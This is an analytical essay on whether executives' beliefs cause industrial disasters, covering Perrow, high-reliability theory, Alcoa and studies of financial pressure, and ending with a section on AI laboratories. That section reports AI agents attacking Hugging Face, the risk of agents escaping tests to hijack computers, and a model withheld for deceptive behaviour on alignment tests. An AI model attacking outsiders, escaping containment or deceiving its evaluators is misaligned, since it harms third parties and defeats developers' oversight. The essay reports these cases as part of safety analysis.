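Investigators see only the companies that had disasters, so their evidence can't show whether cutting maintenance raised the risk. The same disasters could occur in an industry where most companies cut maintenance and the disaster rate was 5% with or without cuts, or in one where fewer did and the companies that cut had six times the risk. Even data on every company would not show that the cuts caused the disasters, since the companies that cut might also have had the oldest plants.

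The inquiries into BP, Occidental and TEPCO mostly tried to explain particular disasters, so they support findings about one site better than general claims about cost-cutting. A coroner can establish that a man died because he fell off a ladder without knowing how many people climb ladders safely, but she would need that number to say how dangerous ladders are. Similarly, a general conclusion about executives would require evidence on companies that cut costs without a disaster, which the investigators didn't collect.

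### Perrow's normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some technologies will have accidents whoever runs them, because they combine two properties. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can observe only indirectly. Tight coupling means that steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order, with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. According to *Book Review*, a summary of Perrow's argument, he had in mind technologies that can kill hundreds of people at once, including refineries and chemical plants.

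Complexity might defeat even careful managers because a large plant has too many combinations of parts for anyone to check. Engineers can study each part of a plant with 1,000 components, but those components form 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible groups of three. Something is always failing somewhere in a large plant, and Perrow argued that an unforeseen combination of failures will sooner or later get past the safeguards. He wrote of Three Mile Island, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, a 2019 essay on the blog Understanding Society).

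The same reasoning partly excuses executives. Investigators who search any complex plant after an accident will find managers who overlooked something, and with better managers the plant might still have had a different accident later.

Under Perrow's theory, executives still bear some responsibility, because they decide whether to run such a plant and how much slack to build into it. Silbey, citing Perrow's later work, argues that talk of safety culture encourages companies to keep investing in systems that are hard to control instead of giving up the most dangerous ones. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, which applies the theory to aviation, points out that complexity and coupling produce an accident only when a small failure occurs first. Maintenance budgets affect how often such failures occur.

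### Replies from Hopkins and from high-reliability research

Andrew Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too ill-defined to show which ones, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. The disasters at Texas City, Macondo and Fukushima support his first point. An overfilled tower, gas entering a well and a flood from the sea were all familiar hazards, and people had already recorded similar events or estimates. Three Mile Island, with its stuck valve and confused operators, fits Perrow's theory better.

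Hopkins's accident studies assume that companies can prevent most disasters. In his book on the gas plant explosion at Longford, Australia, he discusses the safety case, a document in which a company sets out the hazards of its plant and how it will control them. Understanding Society's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019) describes the book as an implicit criticism of Perrow, whose theory is pessimistic about how far safety can improve. Demanding a safety case makes little sense if accidents are bound to happen. But because Hopkins also starts from disasters, his studies can show that a company could have prevented its accident, but not how often companies with the same faults avoid one.

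Researchers on high-reliability organisations studied how aircraft carriers, nuclear submarines, air traffic control and nuclear power plants run dangerous technology with so few accidents. According to Silbey's summary, they credit backup for people and equipment, freedom for staff on the spot to make urgent decisions, extensive training, and mindfulness, which includes preoccupation with failure and reluctance to accept simple explanations. If these researchers are right, leaders who build such habits can prevent accidents that Perrow thought inevitable.

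This research also selects on the outcome, but it picks organisations with good records. The practices they share may be equally common in organisations with bad records. Silbey's list of organisations these researchers studied includes the space shuttle programme, which lost two crews. She complains that when an organisation with the right features proves unsafe, the researchers either blame poor management or change the criteria. Early versions of the theory ruled out learning by trial and error and required a single focus on safety, while later versions valued trial and error and allowed for several goals.

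Sagan tested the theory on the US nuclear arsenal, which has never had an accidental nuclear explosion. He obtained secret records and found repeated near misses. In January 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the conventional explosive in all four went off and scattered radioactive debris. The United States flew such bombers as a backup so that it could retaliate even if an attack destroyed its other weapons. This kind of redundancy, which high-reliability researchers recommend, had created the danger.

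Silbey concludes that only chance prevented a nuclear detonation during the military alerts that Sagan studied. But she also reports that the bombs at Thule were designed to withstand a crash, and that the design worked. The same history can be read as luck or as proof of sound defences, which suggests that neither normal accident theory nor high-reliability theory is precise enough to test on single organisations. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, which proposes an alternative based on systems engineering, criticises both. It calls Perrow "unnecessarily pessimistic" and warns that some high-reliability recommendations could lead to accidents.

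Comparing many similar plants is more informative than inquiries into individual disasters. The 2010 survey of US nuclear sites is some evidence that leadership affects safety, but the correlations were weak enough that technology and luck could explain much of the difference between sites.

### Silbey's criticism of "safety culture"

In a discussion of disasters from Piper Alpha to Fukushima, the National Academies observe that investigators have often named a poor culture as the cause. Silbey argues that blaming culture hides who has power and whose interests a decision serves.

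Silbey points out that managers and workers both gain from safety, but not equally, and that managers have far more authority and resources. Yet much research on safety culture treats an organisation as a group with shared values and measures those values by asking individuals about their attitudes. Responsibility then tends to fall on the people with the least authority. Workers often have critical information about hazards but can't persuade their superiors to believe it, and as unions have declined, workers have lost one way to make managers listen. She found hardly any mention of power, conflict or inequality in the literature that promotes safety culture.

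Silbey's best example is BP, which listed worker fatigue among the root causes of the Texas City explosion. She objects that fatigue was also common at other sites, including some that had no major accident. This shows only that fatigue was not enough by itself, since it could raise the risk at every site and still lead to an explosion at only one. A better objection is that BP stopped looking for causes too soon. Silbey reports that the Baker Panel traced the fatigue to managers who relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more people.

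Her criticism applies better to questionnaires and company campaigns than to the big inquiries. She counts more than 390 uses of "safety culture" in the Panel's roughly 150-page report, but acknowledges that the Panel also described underfunded plants and held the corporate board responsible. The Chemical Safety Board went further and traced the budget cuts to named levels of management.

Silbey's historical argument is more speculative. She found more than 2,250 articles mentioning safety culture between 2000 and 2007, compared with 570 in the decade before. She connects the rise with deregulation and the weakening of unions, insurers and the courts as checks on companies. She claims only that the two trends have an affinity, and their timing can support little more than that.

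If she is right, talk of culture leads people to understate executives' role in disasters, while hindsight leads them to overstate it. These errors may not cancel out, because the first obscures who made a decision and the second makes the danger seem more obvious than it was.

Citing "culture" as a cause can also end an investigation early. *'Culture' as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik, 2015) found this in the Norwegian petroleum industry, where some investigators cited a poor "HSE culture" (health, safety and environment) when they meant little more than that somebody had broken a rule. The explanation is circular if the accident is the only evidence of the poor culture.

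### Snorre A

Measuring the culture before an accident avoids this circular reasoning. At Snorre A, a floating Norwegian platform operated by Statoil, the culture happened to have been measured beforehand. On the evening of 28 November 2004, with 261 people on board, gas alarms went off and the crew found the sea "boiling" with gas. According to *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a review of accident theories by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, the gas came from a well that Statoil had shut in December 2003 because its casing was damaged. The drilling crew was preparing to reuse the well's slot on the seabed when it lost control of the well, and gas escaped through the damaged casing about 1,500 metres below the seabed.

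Financial concerns played some part in the background. Equinor Industriminne's *Helge Lund*, a company history, notes that wells are slow and expensive to drill, so companies have a reason to seek more efficient methods. Wackers and Coeckelbergh (2008) go further in *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery*, criticizing a culture of "business performance optimization" for extending to safety-critical work.

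Stian Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, compared a 2003 staff survey with the reports of two investigations into the blowout. People on the platform had rated safety on a five-point scale, and their answers gave a favourable picture, but the investigators found the opposite. Antonsen concluded that such surveys predict accidents poorly. According to Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, he considered the investigations the more accurate description because investigators are more thorough than surveys and a company badly wants to find the cause of an accident.

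Those reasons are not quite enough. Even thorough investigators know that there was a blowout, and a company that badly wants a cause will probably find one. The survey and the investigation also cover different times. Statoil shut the well in December 2003, so the staff had almost certainly answered the survey before the company decided on the operation that went wrong. A platform-wide average could also miss a weakness among the few people who plan work on wells.

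The survey may have been partly right about the crew. Wackers and Coeckelbergh credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform. An investigator would judge the workforce more harshly by how the blowout began than by how it ended. SINTEF examines the accident from six theoretical perspectives, including Perrow's and the high-reliability school's, and the causes an investigator identifies depend a good deal on which perspective they start with.

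Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues repeated the comparison at a Dutch military helicopter squadron. In September 2013 they gave its 76 pilots and crew a 28-item questionnaire, and 31 replied. Each item offered five descriptions of behaviour, ranging from an immature to a mature safety culture. In October a crew returning from a training mission struck a light post with their helicopter's rotor blades. The researchers, who took no part in the accident investigation, placed its findings on the same scale. On most themes, the staff had described a more mature culture than the investigators found.

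The details show the effect of hindsight. The crew refused its assigned parking spot because it thought the spot was unsafe, and taxied on without the ground marshaller. The co-pilot saw the light post, judged it far enough away and said nothing. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues scored the refusal at the most mature level on their scale but concluded that too much freedom had contributed to the accident. If the blades had missed the post, the refusal would have been a good example of a crew putting safety before convenience.

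The paper's title claims that such surveys predict safety outcomes *inversely*, but one accident and 31 replies cannot establish that. Even a squadron with an excellent culture will occasionally have a collision. A more modest conclusion, that a good survey result is little protection against an accident in the following weeks, agrees with the Norwegian study of three close calls offshore.

### How to get better evidence from inquiries

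Investigators can rely more on warnings written before a disaster than on testimony given after it, because the writers did not know a disaster would follow. Consultants reported an exceptional fear of catastrophe at Texas City weeks before the explosion. But investigators still choose which warnings to quote. To show that a warning was unusual, they would also have to report how many similar warnings the company had received about sites where no disaster followed.

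Comparisons between sister plants can rule out some explanations, but they are less useful for judging the role of executives. After Bhopal, a spokesman for American chemical manufacturers pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Within a year, an accident at a West Virginia plant with the same owner undermined that explanation. The two plants also handled similar dangerous chemicals, so the accidents are consistent with both poor corporate leadership and Perrow's theory. Comparing BP's five refineries doesn't help either, since they shared a chief executive.

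To judge whether executives' priorities caused a disaster, investigators need to compare similar plants with different owners, chosen for some reason other than having failed. The 2011 tsunami in Japan came close to allowing this comparison because it struck several companies' plants, regardless of how well they were run. But wave height and ground elevation differed between the sites.

A stricter test would hide the outcome. Investigators could give outside reviewers the audits, budgets and minutes of five similar sites, one of which later had a disaster, and include only documents from before the disaster. The reviewers would pick the site they thought most dangerous. If they guessed at random, they would be right one time in five, and the probability of being right for at least four of six disasters would be about 1.7%. The investigators could then check which documents had led reviewers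 to the right sites, and whether those documents came from executives or from operating staff.

Investigators would need files from sites that had not failed, which few companies would open willingly. The National Academies recommend that offshore companies assess their safety culture by several methods, including some indicators that are standard across the industry. If companies kept such records routinely, investigators could compare them with the files of the site that exploded. If reviewers did no better than chance at telling which files came from the failed site, the warnings that look plain after a disaster would probably be ones that most companies receive.

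## Do executives' own beliefs matter once money and regulation are counted?

Executives' beliefs probably matter, but the evidence is much thinner than it is for money and regulation. In studies covering hundreds of companies, debt, cash, profit forecasts and government inspections were each associated with differences of roughly 5–15% in injury rates. The evidence on belief comes mostly from a few celebrated chief executives and some small studies of senior managers.

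### Paul O'Neill at Alcoa

Paul O'Neill took charge of Alcoa, the American aluminium producer, in 1987 and made worker safety his first priority. That October he told shareholders, "I intend to go for zero injuries," according to the text published as *Safety will be an indicator that we're making progress* (2015). He said he meant to make Alcoa the safest company in America, and a shareholder then asked about inventories in the aerospace division.

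O'Neill backed up the speech in ways that employees could see. He wanted to display the names of injured workers, and when Alcoa's lawyers warned that this would invite lawsuits, he promised to pay any damages himself. According to EHS Today (2013), he later told an audience that nobody sued in his 13 years there. Alcoa also spent $4 million on safety improvements at one plant in 1988, according to a case study cited in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016). But that plant had had three fatal accidents since 1971, so a less committed chief executive might have spent the money too.

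Alcoa's lost-workday rate fell from 1.86 to 0.23 during O'Neill's tenure, or about 15% a year. The rate is the number of injuries per 100 workers a year that cause at least one missed day of work. ISHN's *Treasury chief gets blunt about safety* (2001) gives a lower end point of 0.14 for February 2001, from a chart O'Neill showed that March. The two end points may cover different periods.

The rate kept falling after O'Neill left, reaching 0.085 in the first nine months of 2013. That is a fall of 4–7% a year, depending on which end point is right. He may have left behind habits and systems that kept working. Or the rate may have kept falling because industrial work in general was getting safer, in which case some of the earlier fall was not his doing either.

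The general trend is unlikely to explain all of the fall in Alcoa's rate. If the trend alone had halved the rate by 2000 (an assumed figure), it would have been 0.93, four times what the company reported. A bigger problem is that other companies also reported very low rates. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the steelmaker USX claimed a rate of 0.24 in 1986 at its mill in Gary, Indiana, down from 1.27 in 1981, against an industry average of 2.32. The mill therefore claimed to have reached in five years, before O'Neill joined Alcoa, about the level that Alcoa reached in thirteen. The newspaper also quoted a sceptic who had seen no good measure of safety at Gary.

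The same doubt applies to Alcoa, because a lost-workday rate is fairly easy to lower without making the work safer. A supervisor can give a worker with a broken finger a desk job so that the injury causes no lost days. Displaying injured workers' names could also discourage reporting. I don't know of any evidence that either happened at Alcoa, and an 88% fall would be hard to explain this way. But the figures come from the company and measure personal safety, so they are weak evidence about its risk of a furnace explosion.

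Alcoa's market value rose from $3 billion in 1986 to $27.5 billion in 2000, so O'Neill's priorities evidently did not do the company serious financial harm. But the stock market also rose severalfold over those years, and one company's results aren't enough to tell whether safety contributed to the gain.

O'Neill's case is also better evidence of his priorities than of how dangerous he thought the work was. Executives who agree on the odds of an accident can still differ on how much they would give up to prevent it. O'Neill told shareholders that Alcoa's safety record was already better than that of the general workforce. He stood out because he found the remaining injuries unacceptable.

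### What senior managers say when researchers ask

Hayes and Maslen point out in *Putting senior management in focus* that safety theorists have stressed the role of top managers for decades, while empirical researchers have kept studying people much lower down. A few studies do examine top managers.

Fruhen, Mearns and colleagues (2014), in *Skills, knowledge and senior managers' demonstrations of safety commitment*, studied 60 senior managers. Those who considered more issues and sources of information when working through a problem did more to demonstrate commitment to safety, as did those who were better at perceiving other people. How much a manager knew about safety made no detectable difference.

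The result for knowledge is weak evidence against the idea that teaching executives about hazards will change what they do. With 60 people, a study has only about a 55% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.27, the size that the better injury studies found for management commitment. The study also measured knowledge of safety, which is different from believing that one's own plant could explode, and its outcome was the commitment executives showed, not accidents.

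In *Safety Intelligence*, Fruhen, Mearns and colleagues looked for the personal qualities that help senior managers develop and carry out safety policies. One part of the study drew on 76 people who reported directly to the chief executives of European air traffic management organisations. They were much closer to the top than the respondents in most surveys. But they saw only what a chief executive did in meetings and had to guess what she believed, much as operators do with a foreman.

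*What does safety commitment mean to leaders?* is more useful for separating belief from pressure. Its researchers interviewed 40 people and surveyed 89, and applied a standard division of commitment into three kinds:

- affective: the leader cares about safety
- normative: the leader feels obliged to look after it
- calculative: the leader thinks neglecting it would cost too much

The three kinds of commitment described leaders' commitment to safety well, and they related to behaviour in much the same way as other types of commitment do. In research on commitment to an employer, affective commitment usually predicts extra effort best and calculative commitment worst. If the same holds for safety, executives who act only because they fear a fine will probably do less than those who care about safety, at least in matters that no fine covers. However, the leaders were describing themselves,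 and people tend to describe their own motives generously.

### Too little money, or too much business

The studies of financial pressure are much larger. Cohn and Wardlaw matched the US government's injury survey to company accounts for 2002–2009 to test whether sites became more dangerous when their owners had less money to spend. They compared each site with itself in other years and allowed for industry and state trends. This rules out explanations based on fixed differences between sites, such as some having always done more dangerous work.

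When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, its sites had 5.6% more injuries the following year than the average site. Injuries that caused at least one missed day of work rose by 6.5%. A site that normally had 50 injuries a year would have about three more. Injuries were related to debt in the previous two years but not to debt in the same year or later years, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt.

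Companies choose how much to borrow, so Cohn and Wardlaw also used three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007–2008, and large swings in the oil price. For each event, they compared sites owned by affected companies with similar sites owned by unaffected ones. A one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow cut injury rates by an estimated 8.4–11.9%, and the effect was stronger in companies with more debt.

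A company's exposure to one event was almost completely uncorrelated with its exposure to the other two, so the three comparisons are nearly independent tests. The best argument for the result is that a hidden cause would have to produce the same pattern three times by coincidence, though Cohn and Wardlaw admit they can't rule this out. In their own data, the simple link between cash flow and injuries disappeared when they compared each site with itself. An older, smaller study by Filer and Golbe also found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that a company can cut safety spending in ways that hurt people without breaking a rule.

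Research has also found that airlines with lower operating margins had more serious accidents, and that Chinese coal mines whose owners had more debt had more deaths. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries rise after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its lenders gain more control, and attributes this to pressure to cut costs.

More money doesn't always make work safer. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and safety violations rose substantially. When a mine simply had more cash, injuries fell. A higher price makes each hour of digging more valuable, so stopping to shore up a tunnel costs more. In these mines, that effect outweighed the benefit of having more money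 for safety.

Both effects appear in the disasters. TEPCO was short of money when it put off the sea wall, whereas Occidental was reportedly earning too much to stop Piper Alpha for maintenance. Investigators can find financial pressure in good years and bad, so finding it after an accident is weaker evidence of a cause than it seems. The mining study helps because it separates the two kinds of pressure before looking at injuries.

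### Companies that just meet their profit forecasts

Investors punish companies that miss analysts' forecasts. When eBay's earnings fell a penny a share short in late 2004, its share price dropped 22%. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) tested whether managers under pressure to meet forecasts neglect safety. They combined injury records for 2002–2011 with company accounts to get more than 35,000 yearly records from individual sites at 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

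The researchers could not observe the strain directly, so they looked for companies that met their earnings forecast or only just beat it. Earlier research had found that such companies adjust their earnings more often than others. OHS Insider, a trade publication, reports that about one worker in 24 was hurt at these companies, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. The difference is about 12%. With other factors controlled for, a company's injury rate was 5–15% higher in periods when it just met the forecast than in other periods.

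If bad management caused both injuries and poor profits, one would expect the worst injury rates among companies that missed their forecasts, not among those that came close to them. The excess injuries also went with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which covers training and supervision. But a company rushing to fill extra orders might have both more injuries and a result close to the forecast without anyone having sacrificed safety to meet it.

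In their 2017 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix*, Caskey and Ozel name three settings where the link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker: industries with strong unions, states where injuries raise an employer's insurance costs more, and companies that depend on government contracts, which a poor safety record can cause them to lose when they bid. They suggest that managers chasing a target overlook injuries because the costs are delayed and hard to see, and that these three conditions make the costs more visible.

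Outside scrutiny can also help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal oversight is weak. Managers at such companies are also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. So the harm seems to come from the target analysts set rather than from their attention.

### Reactors sold to private operators

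If the pursuit of profit generally made hazardous plants more dangerous, the effect should have appeared in American nuclear power around 2000, when states were deregulating electricity and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent producers. The previous owners had charged regulated prices based on their costs, while the new ones sold power at market prices and kept whatever they saved.

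Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at the sold reactors with changes at the rest over the same period. The sold reactors produced more electricity, yet had fewer fires, fewer unplanned events that signal a malfunction, fewer serious enforcement actions, and less radiation exposure among staff. Some policymakers had feared that the buyers would neglect safety. Hausman thinks safety improved because a reactor is cheap to run once built, so each idle day costs its owner a great deal of money, which is a good reason to prevent faults that would shut it down.

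The improvement may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on unplanned shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied in *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, a small or absent improvement is still some evidence against the fear that deregulation would make safety worse.

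Wanting to keep a reactor running can also reduce safety, as it did when FirstEnergy delayed the inspection at Davis-Besse. The owner will repair a pump that keeps shutting down the reactor, but may be slow to look for a crack that might not exist. Hausman's measures would reflect the pump's failures but probably not the crack. She warns that researchers can't measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, that her explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to shut unsafe plants, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs.

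*Organizational Factors Influencing Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nichols, Marcus and colleagues, 1992), an earlier study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examined resources more directly. It used 1985–86 data on 58 plants to predict their 1987–88 records, including unplanned shutdowns, safety system failures and radiation exposure. The predictors included the owner's profits, debts and other business ventures, spending on the plant, and violations that inspectors had found.

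The most consistent predictor of a plant's record was its own earlier record. Plants were more likely to improve when the regulator had identified problems, the owner had money and spent it on solving problems, and other ventures did not distract the company. This fits the idea that pressure, resources and priorities matter together. But the useful predictors differed between measures, and their importance changed when the researchers repeated the analysis on a later period. The researchers warn against relying on any single predictor. With 58 plants and so many candidate predictors, some of the pattern is probably due to chance.

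Nichols and colleagues also found that profit growth, combined with the share of a utility's generating capacity that was nuclear, predicted safety violations and reliability, though the relationship was not linear. They suggest that some combinations of the two lead executives to take more risks. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the utilities' accounts and did not measure executives' attitudes.

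### Random inspections

Inspectors usually visit sites that have just had an accident or a complaint, so inspected sites look more dangerous than others. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not anyone visits. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections in hazardous industries at random, which makes it possible to measure the effect of inspections without either problem.

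Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected employers with 409 others from the same industries and regions. They counted injuries from insurance claims because inspectors often make companies keep better injury logs, which can look like an increase in injuries. The inspected employers had 9.4% fewer injuries afterwards (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of their injuries fell by 26%. Inspections had no detectable effect on jobs, sales or company survival.

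Levine told a House subcommittee that the improvement lasted at least five years. He also called the study a "gold standard" randomised trial, which slightly overstates its design. The researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew its random sample, so they chose the comparison group by matching. For this reason, the U.S. Department of Labor rated the causal evidence as moderate in its review of the paper. It still accepted that inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement, partly because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

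These employers were small, with a single site each and about 34 workers on average. An inspector can see most of the hazards at such a site in a day. A refinery or a reactor is much harder to inspect, as the missed corrosion at Davis-Besse showed. The 9.4% figure is therefore a reasonable estimate for everyday injuries at small firms but a poor guide to how inspections affect process safety.

### What belief adds

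Financial pressure and enforcement seem to affect injury rates under all kinds of executives. Levine's study did not select employers for caring about safety, and Caskey and Ozel found that injuries rose and fell at the same companies as financial pressure changed. Unions, insurance costs and government contracts can apparently substitute in part for an executive's commitment to safety, so I expect that commitment to matter most where these outside checks are weak.

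Enforcement may also work partly through belief. Levine suggests that an inspection might help by forcing repairs, giving the employer information, or making people more aware of safety. His estimate of the savings points towards the last two. He puts the direct saving in insurance costs at about $33,000 per employer over five years, and the total at $98,000–$197,000 once he includes indirect costs such as lost production. If these figures are right, many of these employers could have saved money by acting sooner, and presumably had not realised it. However, the indirect savings are based on executives' estimates in an insurer's survey, and Levine did not measure what compliance cost.

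For disasters, the answer depends largely on who would bear the loss. BP's drilling staff thought that losing control of the Macondo well would cost $1–3 million, but the blowout cost tens of billions. Suppose the chance of a blowout was one in 1,000 (an invented figure) and a precaution would have removed it entirely. The precaution would have been worth at most $3,000 on the staff's estimate, but $30 million if a blowout cost $30 billion. Because BP paid for the blowout itself, a more accurate belief would have justified far more spending on purely commercial grounds.

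Accurate belief is not enough when most of the loss falls on other people. Take an invented company worth $10 billion, whose plant could do $100 billion of damage. A safety measure costs $20 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The measure prevents expected damage of

0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million a year,

so it is well worth having. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected saving is

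0.0005 × $10 billion = $5 million a year.

A chief executive who knew these figures and cared only about shareholders would reject the safety measure. She would approve it only if she overestimated the reduction in risk fourfold, if she cared about people outside the site, or if a regulator required it. Hausman makes the same general point about reactor owners, whose liability for a catastrophe is limited by law.

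An executive also has to turn conviction into action on site. Tony Hayward's stated focus on process safety had barely reached the unit that drilled the Macondo well. O'Neill had an easier job in one respect, because everyday injuries are frequent enough that he could check each month whether his instructions were working. The supervisor trials relied on similarly quick feedback, but explosions are too rare to provide it to a chief executive.

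Researchers could test belief more directly by following chief executives who move between companies. If injuries or leaks fell after the same person took over at each of several companies, her priorities would be a more likely explanation than any one company's finances. But a board that hires a safety-minded chief executive has probably already decided to spend more on safety. Studying unplanned successions, such as those after a sudden death, would partly avoid this problem. Researchers would also need to know what each executive thought about the hazard before the outcome, ideally from a written estimate of its likelihood made when she took the job.

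## What does this imply for AI laboratories?

AI laboratories could copy the older industries' staff surveys and their counts of small failures. Nobody yet has the evidence to say whether a laboratory is safer because its chief executive fears a catastrophe. But several chief executives have published their views on the danger, so the question is easier to study than it was at BP or TEPCO, where investigators had to infer executives' beliefs from budgets and minutes after the disasters.

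### What the chief executives say

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's maker, Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because, in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had attacked another company, Hugging Face. Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, agents pursuing goals nobody had intended could hijack large numbers of computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

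Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he agreed about the need to slow down, and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed all of Amodei's plan. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Altman later praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on AI development.

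Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI companies use for training, called Amodei's concerns a distraction. He said that if the experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down", and that companies already face civil and criminal liability for rogue agents (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). Huang earns more when laboratories train more, but his position on shutting unsafe labs is close to how governments treat reactors, which a regulator can shut. Liability is a weaker safeguard, since damage on the scale that Amodei describes could bankrupt all but the largest companies.

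These statements are better evidence of belief than anything BP's executives left behind, because they predate the outcome. But they are still public statements by people with something to sell. Talk of danger advertises a product's power, and strict rules can burden smaller rivals. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse Anthropic of hype and of trying to shape regulation in its own favour. However, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when he published the essay, and few companies tell prospective investors that their industry may soon cause enormous damage.

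Altman's record is less steady. In 2019 he warned that GPT-2, an early language model, was too dangerous to release in full, and a few years later he gave the public far more capable models for free, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. In a 2026 New Yorker profile he explained the departure of many safety researchers by saying that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety. He also said that the field changes extremely quickly, so he may have revised his opinion as the evidence came in, but his record would look the same if he had been telling each audience what it wanted to hear.

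Amodei gave a date and a scale for the damage he warned "could" happen, but no probability. Without one, nobody can check whether Anthropic's spending on safety matches its chief executive's belief. That check was possible at Fukushima because a government body had estimated the probability of the earthquake.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. The inquiries into Texas City and Piper Alpha reached much the same view about their own industries. But an executive who accepts this argument can believe the hazard is grave and still feel fairly relaxed about his own company. Staff at Davis-Besse knew that reactor tubes would crack, but expected it to happen at another plant first.

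### What the companies decided

In February 2026, months before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the change to competitive pressure. Amodei had been writing about AI's dangers for years by then, so his belief in them was evidently not enough to keep the pledge in place.

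His belief may even have been compatible with dropping it, because part of the hazard is shared between companies. Suppose that four laboratories each have a 1% chance a year of causing a worldwide catastrophe (an invented figure). The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%.

If one of the four laboratories stops, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99³, or about 3.0%. That laboratory has given up its whole business, and about three-quarters of the danger remains. If it was the most careful of the four and its customers moved to the others, the total danger might not fall at all. By contrast, when a refinery manager replaces a corroded pipe, the refinery's workers are safer whatever other oil companies do.

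Competition is a poorer excuse for hazards inside a company's own building. Whether an agent can get out of a test and attack strangers depends on how its developer set up the test, and a rival's recklessness doesn't change that. One would therefore expect a worried chief executive to act alone on containment and security, and to ask for coordination on the overall speed of development. Since July the decisions have roughly followed that pattern:

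- In August OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, for two weeks (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).
- Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- In September both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's.
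- On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems reportedly said that the model had done badly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and had been more deceptive (Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*).
- On 18 November OpenAI published new security rules, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*.

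The cancelled release is the strongest evidence of commitment here, because it followed a bad test result rather than a public scandal over that model. The decision resembles BP's choice to stop drilling at Macondo before reaching the target depth. It is unclear how much OpenAI gave up, since it released a sister model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

The other decisions came after the attack on Hugging Face had embarrassed the industry. BP made promises after Texas City too, and was slow to carry them out. An AI company can change course faster, because it can pause a training run with an instruction, while replacing pipework takes years, but it can reverse the decision just as fast.

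Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and CoinGape reports that within days they had fallen below their offer price of $83. In the studies of ordinary companies, injuries rose with debt and with pressure to meet profit forecasts. CoinGape, which mainly covers cryptocurrency, puts Anthropic's annual revenue at $81 billion and its long-term obligations at nearly $901 billion by 2045. If those figures are roughly right, Anthropic has promised large payments that a long pause would make harder to meet. But analysts also question listed companies, which seemed to help safety at ordinary companies.

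### What the companies' policies commit them to

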